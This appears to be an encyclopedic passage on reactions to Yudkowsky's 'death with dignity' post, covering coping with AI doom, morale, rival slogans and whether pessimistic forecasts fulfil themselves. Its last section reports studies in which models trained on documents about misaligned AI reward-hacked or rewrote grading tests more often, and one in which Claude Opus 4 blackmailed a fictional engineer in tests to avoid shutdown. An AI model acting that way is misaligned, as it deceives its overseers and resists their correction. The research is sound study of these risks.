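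Other people wrote essays about how they coped. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected these in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* after the April post had prompted much discussion, and published a larger edition in April 2023, after AI had advanced much further. They thought there was no single right way to respond and included conflicting advice. The LessWrong user TurnTrout, for example, argued that people who expect a terrible future do not have to be "downtrodden and glum about it", while an older essay by Yudkowsky in the collection defends sorrow as a rational response to terrible things. A third writer, Valentine, thought many people used talk of AI risk to avoid some pain of their own, and advised those who were wearing themselves out to stop.

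In "A Way to Be Okay" (2023), Duncan Sabien, who had worked at MIRI, suggested that people judge themselves by what they do about alignment rather than by how it turns out. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he describes someone whose idea of victory is having done their best with what they had. The end of humanity would still be a tragedy for this person, but Sabien writes that it "can't quite cut at the core of you". Gretta Duleba put more weight on acceptance in a companion essay, written in parallel with Sabien's. She advised readers to grieve deliberately for the future they had expected, to notice the good hours within bad months, and to feel free to work on something else.

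Sabien's standard resembles Yudkowsky's dignity but is easier to meet. Someone who works well for years on an idea that fails may earn no dignity points, but they still succeed by Sabien's standard. His standard therefore protects people better against despair, though it is less useful for choosing a project.

The 2023 edition also listed eight therapists and a dozen coaches, most of them somewhat familiar with alignment or with effective altruists. One therapist had several clients who worked on AI safety, and one coach had helped several people through existential dread about AI. Another therapist was fully booked when the list came out. People were clearly seeking help, but the list can't show how many had read the April post or whether more people wanted help than before. New posts about mental health in AI safety still linked to the collection in December 2025 and August 2026.

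Scammell and DivineMango's advice included writing on "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person should treat whatever happens as theirs to prevent, though they warned that it might overburden some people. One commenter who had tried to live by it reasoned that if everything was their fault and terrible things kept happening, they must have evil intentions. They had come to suspect that they were a "partly-demonic entity" who might destroy the world just by starting conversations that sped up AI. They pointed out that ordinary therapy teaches nearly the opposite, including that people should not depend on controlling what others do. Another commenter doubted that most people would go so far, but agreed that such advice could feel oppressive at the wrong time.

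### Ruby's second guide

By April 2025 Ruby thought his earlier advice was fine but incomplete, because it was meant for people in the first weeks after a shock. He had since spent three years expecting that everyone he loved would probably die, which *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares to having a terminally ill relative, except that everybody has the illness. He had once believed that technology would let people live for thousands of years, so he was grieving for much more than an ordinary lifespan. He had also become a father, and did not know whether his daughter would live to be a teenager. He put the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%, but was unsure of the figure.

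In 2022 Ruby had told readers to give themselves time to come to terms with the news, but now he assumed that the bad feelings would keep coming back and explained how to live with them. He drew on acceptance and commitment therapy and dialectical behavior therapy, which teach people to tolerate painful emotions instead of struggling against them. People can accept a feeling in this sense without accepting the situation behind it. Ruby thought it was legitimate for people to change how they felt by correcting their beliefs or changing the world, but not by deceiving or distracting themselves.

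He recommended sleep, friends, play and meaningful work, and thought people should sacrifice less of the present when their efforts were unlikely to make much difference. But he did not think a good person would give up and retire to the countryside. He described his own work as "creating space for miracles", which is very close to what Yudkowsky had said in 2021.

Ruby also saw that feelings could distort the forecast. Someone who expects doom may become depressed, and depression makes people's predictions gloomier. He was also tempted to raise his p(doom) because certainty, even of something terrible, can be easier to bear than doubt. Readers who accepted the forecast while feeling low therefore had reason to reconsider it when they felt better.

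Ruby had written that nearly everyone spent too little time looking at the danger, and that he was willing to look at it too much, even if this did him some harm, to make up for them a little. One commenter thought his approach resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder. The commenter described a person who decides that too few people take doom seriously and tries to compensate with mental rituals that keep it constantly in mind.

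Both recommended exposure and response prevention, in which people face what they fear without performing the ritual that usually relieves it. Ruby suggested facing painful thoughts of doom, but the commenter suggested that he spend a minute or two in private believing that doom was unlikely. The commenter said they kept doom third on a list of things they cared about, after their job and family.

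The commenter had found a weak point in Ruby's argument, although a forum comment is no basis for a diagnosis. Ruby worried that people who never think about the danger will act as if they did not believe in it. That is a good reason to think about it sometimes, but it does not explain how thinking about it too much would help anyone else.

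## Does the message demoralize?

Several critics of the April post accepted its forecast, at least for the sake of argument, and objected only to the attitude it recommended. They argued that people work less when success seems out of reach, and that telling them to work for a dignified death discourages them more than the forecast alone would. They concluded that Yudkowsky should not have recommended this attitude, because he could have recommended one that was just as truthful and less discouraging. Their conclusion also assumes that any benefits of the framing were too small to make up for the lost motivation, which they seldom defended.

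### Whether people need a real chance of winning

Yudkowsky agreed that hopeless odds make it hard to keep working, and he offered dignity as a remedy. One commenter thought people could manage without good odds, since they try hard at video games such as Project Zomboid, in which the player always dies in the end. The commenter also saw that the comparison is imperfect, because a player can see how long they have lasted and whether they did better than last time. Dignity points are supposed to give alignment researchers something similar, but nobody can tell how many they have earned.

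Another commenter, a member of Scientist Rebellion, compared the situation with climate activism. Scientists in the group go to jail for their protests, and the commenter wrote that members had become too depressed to act. The group came to see depression as a main threat to its work. It set up task forces and training to prevent burnout, and it asked members which activities made a difference, which they found rewarding, and what would let them continue for another decade. The commenter said this was working, and that optimism was "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that makes people act. They gave no figures, and an activist group hears mostly from members who have stayed.

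Psychologists have studied a related subject, fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behavior by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The paper found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. They worked better when they told people that they could do what was recommended and that it would help, and when the action was needed only once rather than repeatedly.

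These results suggest that frightening people does not usually paralyze them. But a typical fear appeal recommends something that reduces the danger, such as getting a vaccine. Yudkowsky told his readers that nothing they could do was likely to save them, and alignment research takes years of repeated effort. A frightening message works better when people believe they can act to reduce the danger, and his forecast takes away most of that belief. He tries to restore some of it by giving people a goal they can still make progress towards.

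*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But none of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted, and several made them do less. Alarming messages may be more effective at getting people to discuss a problem than to work on it.

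The closest evidence on AI comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. The study measured concern, so it does not show whether the headlines made anyone more or less willing to act.

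Most people in these studies were members of the public who gave a message a few minutes of attention. Alignment researchers had already chosen the work and knew about the danger, so one essay might affect them less. However, many of them heard the forecast repeatedly from someone they admired, who also told them their own work would probably fail. The experiments are a reason to think that people need something useful to do more than they need good odds, but they do not measure how much discouragement a committed researcher can bear.

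### What the word "dignity" adds

Readers who lost heart after the April post may have been reacting only to the forecast. For example, the reader who planned to "go into art" if the chance of success was literally zero was reacting to the odds. To show that the framing did further harm, critics had to hold the forecast constant.

In the top-ranked comment, AI_WAIFU swore at the post and said they expected it to push readers into "ineffective doomerism". They said they would not fight nearly as hard for dignity, whatever the odds, and did not want to survive and look back on having made it their goal. They wanted "a catgirl volcano lair", a joking name for a future worth having, and suspected that other people needed something similar to work for. They intended to think carefully about their next move, make a plan and get to work.

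AI_WAIFU also thought the post betrayed the spirit of the community's favorite fictional heroes, including the Harry Potter of Yudkowsky's own fan fiction. One commenter objected that authors design heroes to entertain. Another replied that Yudkowsky had written Harry as an example of how a rationalist should behave, so the comparison was fair.

Vaniver, another LessWrong user, answered with a story about someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The project looks more and more hopeless, but the prize is so great that they can't bear to give it up. They would do better to lower their ambitions and perhaps invent a flying car. The story is a good argument against choosing a goal for the energy it inspires, but it is weaker against AI_WAIFU's position, because AI_WAIFU had promised to plan carefully and had not claimed that any existing plan would work.

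Jeffrey Ladish made a more specific complaint about the phrase in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their own lives. The phrase usually means accepting death and no longer fighting it. Yudkowsky had defined dignity in nearly the opposite way, but Ladish found the usual meaning hard to ignore. Another commenter shared much of Yudkowsky's reasoning but thought the usual meaning alone made it a bad slogan. They guessed that Yudkowsky had in mind a soldier who keeps fighting to the end.

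Some people disliked the word "dignity" even outside the post. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Devin found it upsetting in a later piece by Soares, though Devin respected MIRI and thought its work worthwhile. A defender of MIRI apologized for the distress and suggested that, if the word helped some people and hurt others, somebody could explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier.

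Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him their motivation "had taken a hit from Eliezer's constant 'all your plans will fail' talk". Ladish took this as a sign that the problem was real but did not know how large it was. The report is secondhand and anonymous, but it is among the best evidence that someone already in the field lost motivation. It is weaker evidence against the "death with dignity" framing, because the researcher was complaining that Yudkowsky kept dismissing people's plans, which he could have done under any slogan. Ladish himself thought it very important that Yudkowsky keep finding flaws in plans.

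### Open despair at MIRI

MIRI's own staff were exposed to its leaders' pessimism every day. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (MIRI, 2023) quotes Soares on why he was handing the senior role to Malo Bourgon. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. He also described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had long run the organization day to day. A commenter asked why anyone would want to preserve the status quo if morale was low.

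Bourgon answered that MIRI's staff were, on average, pretty pessimistic, and that the situation had felt increasingly dire to most of them. He added that Soares and Yudkowsky "very much wear their despair on their sleeve", and that so much despair from its chief executive and its founder had been rough for MIRI. He hoped to "rally the troops" more successfully than Soares had.

The commenter was surprised that MIRI's leaders showed their despair so openly. They argued that if showing despair helped an organization reach its goals, people would call it good morale, not bad. They knew of nothing in Yudkowsky's essays on rationality to suggest that despair helps anyone think or work. They predicted that MIRI's only reply would be that despair was the most accurate response to the facts, but they did not believe that each set of facts calls for one particular emotion. If they were right, someone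 could accept Yudkowsky's odds and still be cheerful, as Leahy and others were.

The commenter also thought that a "Team Optimism" had formed in opposition to what it saw as a "Team Despair". Someone else replied that this got the history backwards. They said many optimists had kept failing to take in the arguments for pessimism until some people decided to be extremely blunt, and that any division into teams came afterwards.

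Bourgon's answer gives the critics some of their best support. His colleagues already shared much of the forecast, so any harm from their leaders' open despair was in addition to any harm from the forecast itself. But he did not say how much each had contributed, and he was describing years of close contact with two gloomy people, which is very different from reading one post. He was also explaining why he might do some parts of the job better than Soares.

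The commenter who quoted Soares left out his next sentence, which said that the situation had changed somewhat in the past year because greater awareness of AI had opened up "new social and political possibilities". In January 2024 MIRI also wrote of "a glimmer of hope", although it still thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders had become a little more hopeful after finding something that might work, which fits the research on efficacy.

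### Playing to your outs

Ladish took his alternative from a conversation about the April post with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose brought up the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player may be tempted to limit the damage and take small gains, but this nearly always fails if they are far enough behind. A good player looks for "outs", cards that would still let them win if they drew them or if their opponent failed to, and prepares for one of those events, however unlikely. If two cards in a forty-card deck would win the game, playing for them on the next draw wins one time in twenty, while limiting the damage may never win.

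Ladish thought "playing to your outs" was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but he cared about the connotations, because "playing" suggested someone careful and engaged rather than resigned. He also rejected Yudkowsky's advice against focusing one's emotions on a goal one will probably miss. Imagining a glorious future helped Ladish get up in the morning, and he believed he could keep that hope while facing the odds honestly. He was very confident that the dignity framing was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that his own would help similar people, but not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's for everybody.

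Joe Collman replied that people facing AI, unlike card players, do not know their outs, the ways they could still win. They may mistake a hopeless plan for an out or overlook most of the real ones, and if they play to the few they can think of, they may ruin others without noticing. Collman seriously advised anyone who adopted the phrase "play to your outs" to imagine a person screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. Another commenter added that in a complicated game, a player's best hope is sometimes that the next few turns go better than expected, and in that case ordinary good play is better than any gamble.

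Ladish admitted he did not know of any outs. He was working on things that outs might require and hoping somebody would find one. His post had already told readers without an out to start looking, for instance by searching for new alignment strategies, recruiting exceptional researchers or finding policies that would buy time. This answers the charge of recklessness fairly well, but it leaves little of the card-game analogy, because somebody who follows this advice will do much the same things as somebody trying to earn dignity points.

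Critics also worried that the phrase would encourage rash plans. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* includes a brief reply that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Collman wanted more than this, because it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment. He expected the post to have a good effect on a large majority of readers but feared that a few exceptions could outweigh the benefit. If a reckless plan did fifty times as much harm as a good plan did good, the phrase would have to inspire more than fifty good plans for every reckless one to do more good than harm.

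Ladish thought the concern was legitimate but said people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult killed more than a dozen people, so the example is not very reassuring.

A different commenter pointed out that even a real out may not be worth the sacrifice. In most games, any win is better than any defeat, so a losing player should sacrifice anything for a chance to win. In life, a drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it made survival 2% more likely, but not if it added only 0.02%. Someone playing to their outs would take the step in both cases if nothing better were available. But Yudkowsky's dignity points have the same flaw, because they count only survival. He relied on separate ethical rules to forbid terrible means, and Ladish agreed with those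 rules.

Ladish was frustrated at having to keep repeating them. He compared it to telling people to stand up to bullies and then having to remind them not to murder anyone. He thought the shortage of people trying to think of good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. Collman was more afraid of the dangerous plans. Neither had any figures, and a reader's choice between the two slogans may depend on whether Ladish or Collman is right.

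The commenter who had disliked Yudkowsky's slogan was not satisfied with Ladish's either. They imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, all playing to their own outs and often working at cross-purposes. They thought the phrase gave these people an illusion of strategy, and suspected that readers liked it because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's. This is a fair criticism of Ladish's strategic advice, but he had set out to find a less depressing phrase.

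Other readers suggested "die with honor", "die fighting with dignity" and an acronym, DISCO, for dying with integrity, sanity, courage and optimization. One commenter replied that any phrase beginning with "dying with" sounds as though the speaker has given up and is going through the motions. Another proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the April post, which would have left its account of the odds unchanged. So Yudkowsky had alternatives that were just as truthful and that some readers found less discouraging, though it is less clear that they would have discouraged heroics as effectively.

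### What the framing was for

One commenter explained that the word "dignity" could help people choose between plans when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about 0%. People can't tell which plan makes survival likelier, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. The commenter compared this to tidying a program's code without knowing where the bugs are. The approach only works if people judge dignity more accurately than they judge small changes in the odds, and the commenter acknowledged that anyone who doubted this should reject the framing. People would also have to understand dignity as behaving sanely and caring about the outcome, rather than as avoiding fuss.

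Connor Leahy, who led the alignment company Conjecture, gave a similar defense in an interview. He thought many people were not smart enough to decide what to do by working out the consequences. By his test, anyone who concluded that they should blow up TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced computer chips, was one of them. He thought these people would do better to aim at dying with dignity, because that would reliably lead them to actions more likely to save the world.

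Leahy attributed his disagreement with AI_WAIFU to how they valued futures in which humanity loses. He thought AI_WAIFU gave those futures no value, while he and Yudkowsky valued them according to how close humanity had come to winning. He considered this a much healthier way to deal with the problem, and he stayed energetic while holding this attitude. He expected to die, but planned to have "a great time along the way" and "go down swinging". He was also building up his new company and wanted to hire more people than he could afford.

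Another commenter, who said they knew "basically nothing about psychology", thought the framing might do more good later than at first. If Yudkowsky was right, any miracle would probably have to come when AGI was very close, and the important people would need to be calm enough to use it. People who had already come to terms with the prospect of death might be less likely to panic. If the commenter was right, a survey of morale in the weeks after the post would have picked up most of the harm but missed the benefit.

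A more conciliatory reader thought each framing was useful at a different stage. They wrote that if Yudkowsky had announced a "Play To Your Outs" strategy, it would have done less to make people face reality, and so less to keep them from deceiving themselves or breaking ethical rules. But they expected many people who had already absorbed that lesson to work better by thinking about outs from day to day. The reader had gone through a period of mourning in October 2017 and considered it important, but did not think mourning was "the right air to be breathing hour-to-hour" at work.

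This answers the charge better than a general defense of either slogan, because it explains how the April post could help someone who read it once, while constant gloom from two leaders wore down the people around them.

### Whose motivation counts

Some readers found the framing a relief. Anna Salamon compared it to feeling her feet on the ground. She liked the advice not to get stuck having to believe, or pretend, that everything would work out. She wasn't sure that humanity would fail, and thought Yudkowsky might be overconfident. Since she hadn't accepted his forecast, her relief is evidence that the attitude itself can help. But she also recognized what AI_WAIFU meant by "ineffective doomerism". She could imagine people replacing a fixed belief in some successful plan with an equally fixed belief in death, and being no more in touch with reality than before.

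Bensinger, a MIRI employee, wrote that he loved both AI_WAIFU's comment and the April post. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people in touch with reality and AI_WAIFU was trying to keep them motivated. He told readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, since they knew themselves best. He expected Yudkowsky's framing to help a number of people working on the problem, "possibly a minority" but not a tiny one, and would not have recommended it to everyone.

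Bensinger's advice is sensible for people who know of several attitudes and have the energy to experiment. Another defender of the framing was too optimistic in thinking that people who found it harmful would not use it. Readers can't tell how a piece of writing will affect them until they have read it, and someone who is depressed by it may not feel like looking for another framing. AI_WAIFU's comment and Ladish's post probably reduced the harm by giving discouraged readers something else to try.

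Devin thought the choice of words should depend on their purpose. People describing how they cope can use whatever language works for them, but people trying to reach others have to consider how their audience will react. The April post was both a personal statement and a public recommendation, so Yudkowsky could reasonably defend its language as his own way of coping, while critics could reasonably object to its effect on readers.

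Nobody seems to have tested how many people each framing suits. Someone could give new researchers the same forecast, recommend dying with dignity to some, playing to their outs to others and no particular attitude to the rest, and check several months later how much work they had done. Until then, the evidence consists of a few people's accounts of their own reactions. They can reliably say how the words made them feel, but less reliably how hard they would have worked under another slogan.

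### The case for candor

Some of the April post's defenders did not think it had to motivate anyone. One commenter wrote that seeing it so strongly upvoted made them feel they were "going crazy". They had not enjoyed it and did not expect it to make them more productive, so they asked other readers to explain their votes. A few replied that it had motivated them. Many others said it was true or important, or that people should share their beliefs openly. One admitted to "a weird bias towards truth regardless of consequences", and another wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug. The post's karma is therefore weak evidence of its effect on morale.

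Bensinger upvoted the post partly because it encouraged people to talk candidly about how they saw the situation. Another reader was not sure "candid" was the right word, because it had taken them so long to work out whether the post expressed Yudkowsky's real opinions.

Vaniver gave a practical argument against hiding bad news to keep spirits up. Telling people that alignment is easy might attract researchers, but it could also make the companies building AI reckless. They would get the impression that someone else was taking care of the danger and that developing AI was a good thing to do.

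One commenter expected the post to strongly demotivate some people and psychologically harm some of them, but still thought Yudkowsky should have written it, because they put more value on people honestly saying what they believed. This is a strong argument for publishing the forecast, but a much weaker one for the framing. Yudkowsky could have stated the same odds just as honestly and told his readers to play to their outs.

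## Is the forecast self-fulfilling?

Candor is harder to defend if telling people that humanity will fail helps to make it fail. The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of effect in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false, but that people make true by believing it and acting on it. He imagined a solvent bank that collapses because its depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", in which a forecast leads people to prevent what it predicted. For example, a town that builds a levee after a flood warning may stay dry.

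People sometimes call a forecast self-fulfilling when they only mean that it does harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving AI, and a respected researcher announces that the chance is 1%. Half the field quits in response, and the true chance falls to 6%. In a world of eight billion people, that means 320 million more expected deaths. The forecast did harm, but it was not self-fulfilling, because 1% was too low when the researcher announced it and is still too low.

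The announcement would have to drive out far more people to make its forecast come true. If each halving of the field cuts the chance of survival to 60% of what it was, the field would have to halve about four and a half times to bring that chance from 10% to 1%, leaving about one researcher in 23.

| Response to the announcement of 1% | True chance before | True chance after | Kind of forecast |
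|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researchers leave | 10% | 6% | Harmful, but still false |
| All but one in 23 leave | 10% | 1% | Self-fulfilling |
| The number of researchers doubles | 10% | about 17% | Self-defeating |
| Nobody changes course | 1% | 1% | Accurate from the start |

If humanity then died, nobody could tell from the outcome which of these had happened. With a 6% chance of survival, humanity dies in 94 cases out of 100. In 90 of those, it would have died even without the announcement, and in the other four, the researcher helped to cause the disaster. Critics can reasonably object to those four cases even though the chance of survival never fell to the forecast 1%.

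### If nothing can help, what is there to spoil?

A defender of the April post could answer the charge with a dilemma. If effort makes no difference to survival, discouraging it does no harm. If it does, the forecast was too pessimistic, and critics should correct it instead of complaining that Yudkowsky published it.

The dilemma leaves out the case Yudkowsky described, in which effort matters but the odds are terrible anyway. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.2%, and discouragement lowers it to 0.1%. "Almost no chance" fairly describes both figures, yet humanity's chances have halved, a loss of about one dignity point. Because he measures dignity in log-odds, Yudkowsky can say that work is worth doing without admitting that he was too gloomy. But he can't dismiss discouragement as harmless, because by his own measure a post that drove away useful researchers would have made humanity's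 death less dignified.

Yudkowsky's reasoning does not resolve the dilemma in the passages where he wrote as if the chance of survival were literally zero. A probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which no project can raise. Bensinger had explained that the "0%" was loose talk, but a reader who took it literally had no reason to keep working and, if the chance really was zero, did no harm by stopping.

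The charge that the forecast is self-fulfilling applies most strongly to Yudkowsky's prediction that humanity would not even try very hard to solve alignment. People can make that prediction true by believing it, whereas believing that alignment is hard doesn't make it hard. A researcher whose work will only help if many others contribute has less reason to stay in a field when everyone expects the others to leave. The depositors in Merton's bank run were in much the same position, since each had good reason to withdraw once the others did.

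### Researchers and officials who give up

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish worried that Yudkowsky's framing in the April post would discourage people "from even trying to come up with good plans at all", and he called the shortage of motivation a real threat to humanity's chances. His evidence was a secondhand report that one researcher had lost motivation. Several readers, however, said the post had persuaded them to start working on alignment. These accounts don't show whether the field gained or lost effort overall.

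The harm also depends on who leaves. Yudkowsky thought most of the field's research was worthless, so on his view most departures would hardly change the odds, though losing someone like Olah would matter. Christiano thought ordinary research could teach people a good deal, so on his view the same departures would do much more damage. People who disagree about the forecast will therefore disagree about how much harm it does, even if they agree on how many researchers quit.

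Officials and company managers might also turn fatalistic, like the DeepMind managers in Yudkowsky's imagined scene, who use the forecast as one reason to do what it warns about. Critics have not cited a well-documented case of a real manager or official reasoning this way. When President Trump dismissed the need for guardrails in 2026, he did not claim that it was too late for them.

Fatalism could still do more damage in politics than in research. One good idea might solve a technical problem no matter what others believe. But a government has little reason to restrict its own companies if it expects every other government to cheat, and an agreement can fail just because nobody expects it to hold. Yudkowsky predicted that Facebook would go ahead if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, and anyone who believed him had less reason to ask those two to stop.

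One commenter on the April post feared that people would stop believing the forecast. The commenter expected a gap between the first AGI and the most dangerous ones, during which people could still do useful alignment work. But by then AI researchers would be pointing out that AGI had arrived and everyone was still alive, and they would ridicule Yudkowsky and MIRI. This false alarm would leave people unprepared for a real one, which is nearly the reverse of Merton's bank run. Yudkowsky had not said that the first AGI would kill everyone at once, but the commenter thought his rhetoric encouraged that interpretation.

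### Builders who liked the sound of it

A warning that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful can also attract people who want to build it. On 3 February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said in the same post (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023) that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

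Altman was in a good position to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI, but he was also writing about a prominent critic of his company and may have enjoyed giving him unwanted credit. Even if he was sincere, his remark is not evidence against the April 2022 post, which appeared years after DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) were founded. The remark concerns Yudkowsky's earlier influence, some of which may not have come from pessimism, since he began by promoting faster AI.

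The people Yudkowsky inspired to build AGI also can't have believed his later forecast. Someone who thinks that any AGI will almost certainly kill everyone has no reason to start a company to build it. The founders more likely accepted that AGI was possible and enormously important, but rejected or never heard the claim that nobody could control it. A commenter on the April post described a similar pattern, saying that Yudkowsky was extremely good at attracting attention to a subject but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted about it. The commenter pointed to Altman as a genius at getting people to do what he wants.

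The remark appears first in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online discussion that collected possible cases. One contributor thought "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had probably helped to cause Project Stargate, a huge plan to build data centers for OpenAI. The contributor reasoned that the essays had helped persuade the Republican party to take AI seriously. Aschenbrenner had urged the United States to stay ahead of China, so if this is right, he got something close to what he asked for. Yudkowsky may also have sped up AI, but that was the opposite of what he asked for, so only Aschenbrenner's essays resemble a prophecy that people fulfilled because they believed it.

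### Text about hostile AI as training data

The most thoroughly tested mechanism works through AI training data and doesn't require any person to believe the forecast. Companies train language models on vast amounts of internet text, including stories and essays in which AI turns against people. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training a model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful AI makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He was writing about a whole category of training text, of which the April post is at most a tiny part.

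Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had published a preliminary test that January, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used an AI to write two sets of documents about the company's model Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, and the other said Claude never did this. The documents discussed the behavior without giving examples of it. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other.

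In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One model showed no increase, and the researchers did not know why. They then gave the Haiku models more realistic versions of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This removed almost all of the increase in the worst behavior, such as deceiving the user or rewriting the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects remained.

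Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs in risky situations making harmful choices for one version and good choices for the other.

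The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, told them to answer as an AI assistant, and offered them one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

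| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support Turner's general idea much better than they support blaming pessimists. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six percentage points, and the effect did not spread to other situations. After the researchers trained all the models as assistants, the one trained on these extra documents selected misaligned actions less often than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need examples of bad behavior in its training data before later training can suppress that behavior. But the timing mattered,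 and some models that were given such documents only near the end of their initial training stayed worse afterwards.

Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference. But the filter removed nearly everything on the subject, from news to stories about murderous computers, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings by people like Yudkowsky. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The test had the models choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

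Anthropic has since blamed this kind of text for misbehavior in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, which in tests sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in its original training, "most likely" from science fiction. One piece of evidence was that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

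Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on new stories about AIs that behaved well. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories help, but nobody removed the bad stories to see whether they had caused the behavior. Anthropic was less careful in a statement reported in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), which said the behavior came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This description could cover Yudkowsky's essays as well as films about killer robots, but the experiments did not test the two separately.

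The April post alone can hardly have mattered in this way. If it is about 10,000 tokens long, Hu and colleagues used about 15,000 times as much text to produce their effect, and Tice and colleagues used more than half a million times as much. A critic could reply that each essay adds to a large body of similar writing. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge against writing about AI risk in general, arguing that publishing detailed descriptions of a threat may make AI more likely to carry it out.

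Turner added a warning that the answer was to change how companies train AI, not to stop people discussing how it might go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI scenario that inspired the question about the successor, had asked for the warning, which Turner at first thought too defensive. Turner also doubted that pessimists could make much difference by censoring themselves, given the trillions of other tokens in the training text. But he thought a lot of speculation about doom was misleading, and that the world would have been better off without it.

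Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that it was hard to describe a situation in which the warnings would have been a mistake. If ordinary human writing can't make an AI misaligned, the warnings did no harm, and if it can, people need to be told. Warnings would be a mistake only if text about misaligned AI were dangerous and all other writing were safe. Even then, *2001: A Space Odyssey* had made the idea of a murderous computer familiar long before the warnings. Randall's argument is a good one against total silence, but it doesn't show that every further essay is harmless.

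Raemon doubted that any of this would matter for long. He thought a superhuman AI would discover the advantages of deception for itself. He also wanted to use slightly superhuman systems to align much stronger ones, and those systems would need to know how alignment fails. Turner replied that he was worried that training a model on the statement that AIs deceive might strengthen its tendency to do so, and that he was not trying to keep AI ignorant of deception.

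Yudkowsky would have his own reason to discount this mechanism, since he wrote in the April post that training an AI to appear friendly does not make it want to be friendly once its abilities go far beyond its training. If he is right, cleaner training text would improve a model's answers on tests like these without making a much more capable model safe. Turner himself said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

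### Whether silence would have been safer

Yudkowsky defended speaking plainly by saying that he had already tried not to panic people, that this had not worked, and that no plans remained for a panic to disrupt. But he had been writing about the danger itself for nearly two decades. He had held back only how hopeless he thought the situation was, and even that had been public since the transcripts of November 2021. The failure of this partial silence does not show that openness works better, since both might fail. And if there was nothing left to disrupt, he was relying on the first half of the dilemma, in which discouragement does no harm. That fits badly with dignity points, which are meant to make very small chances count.

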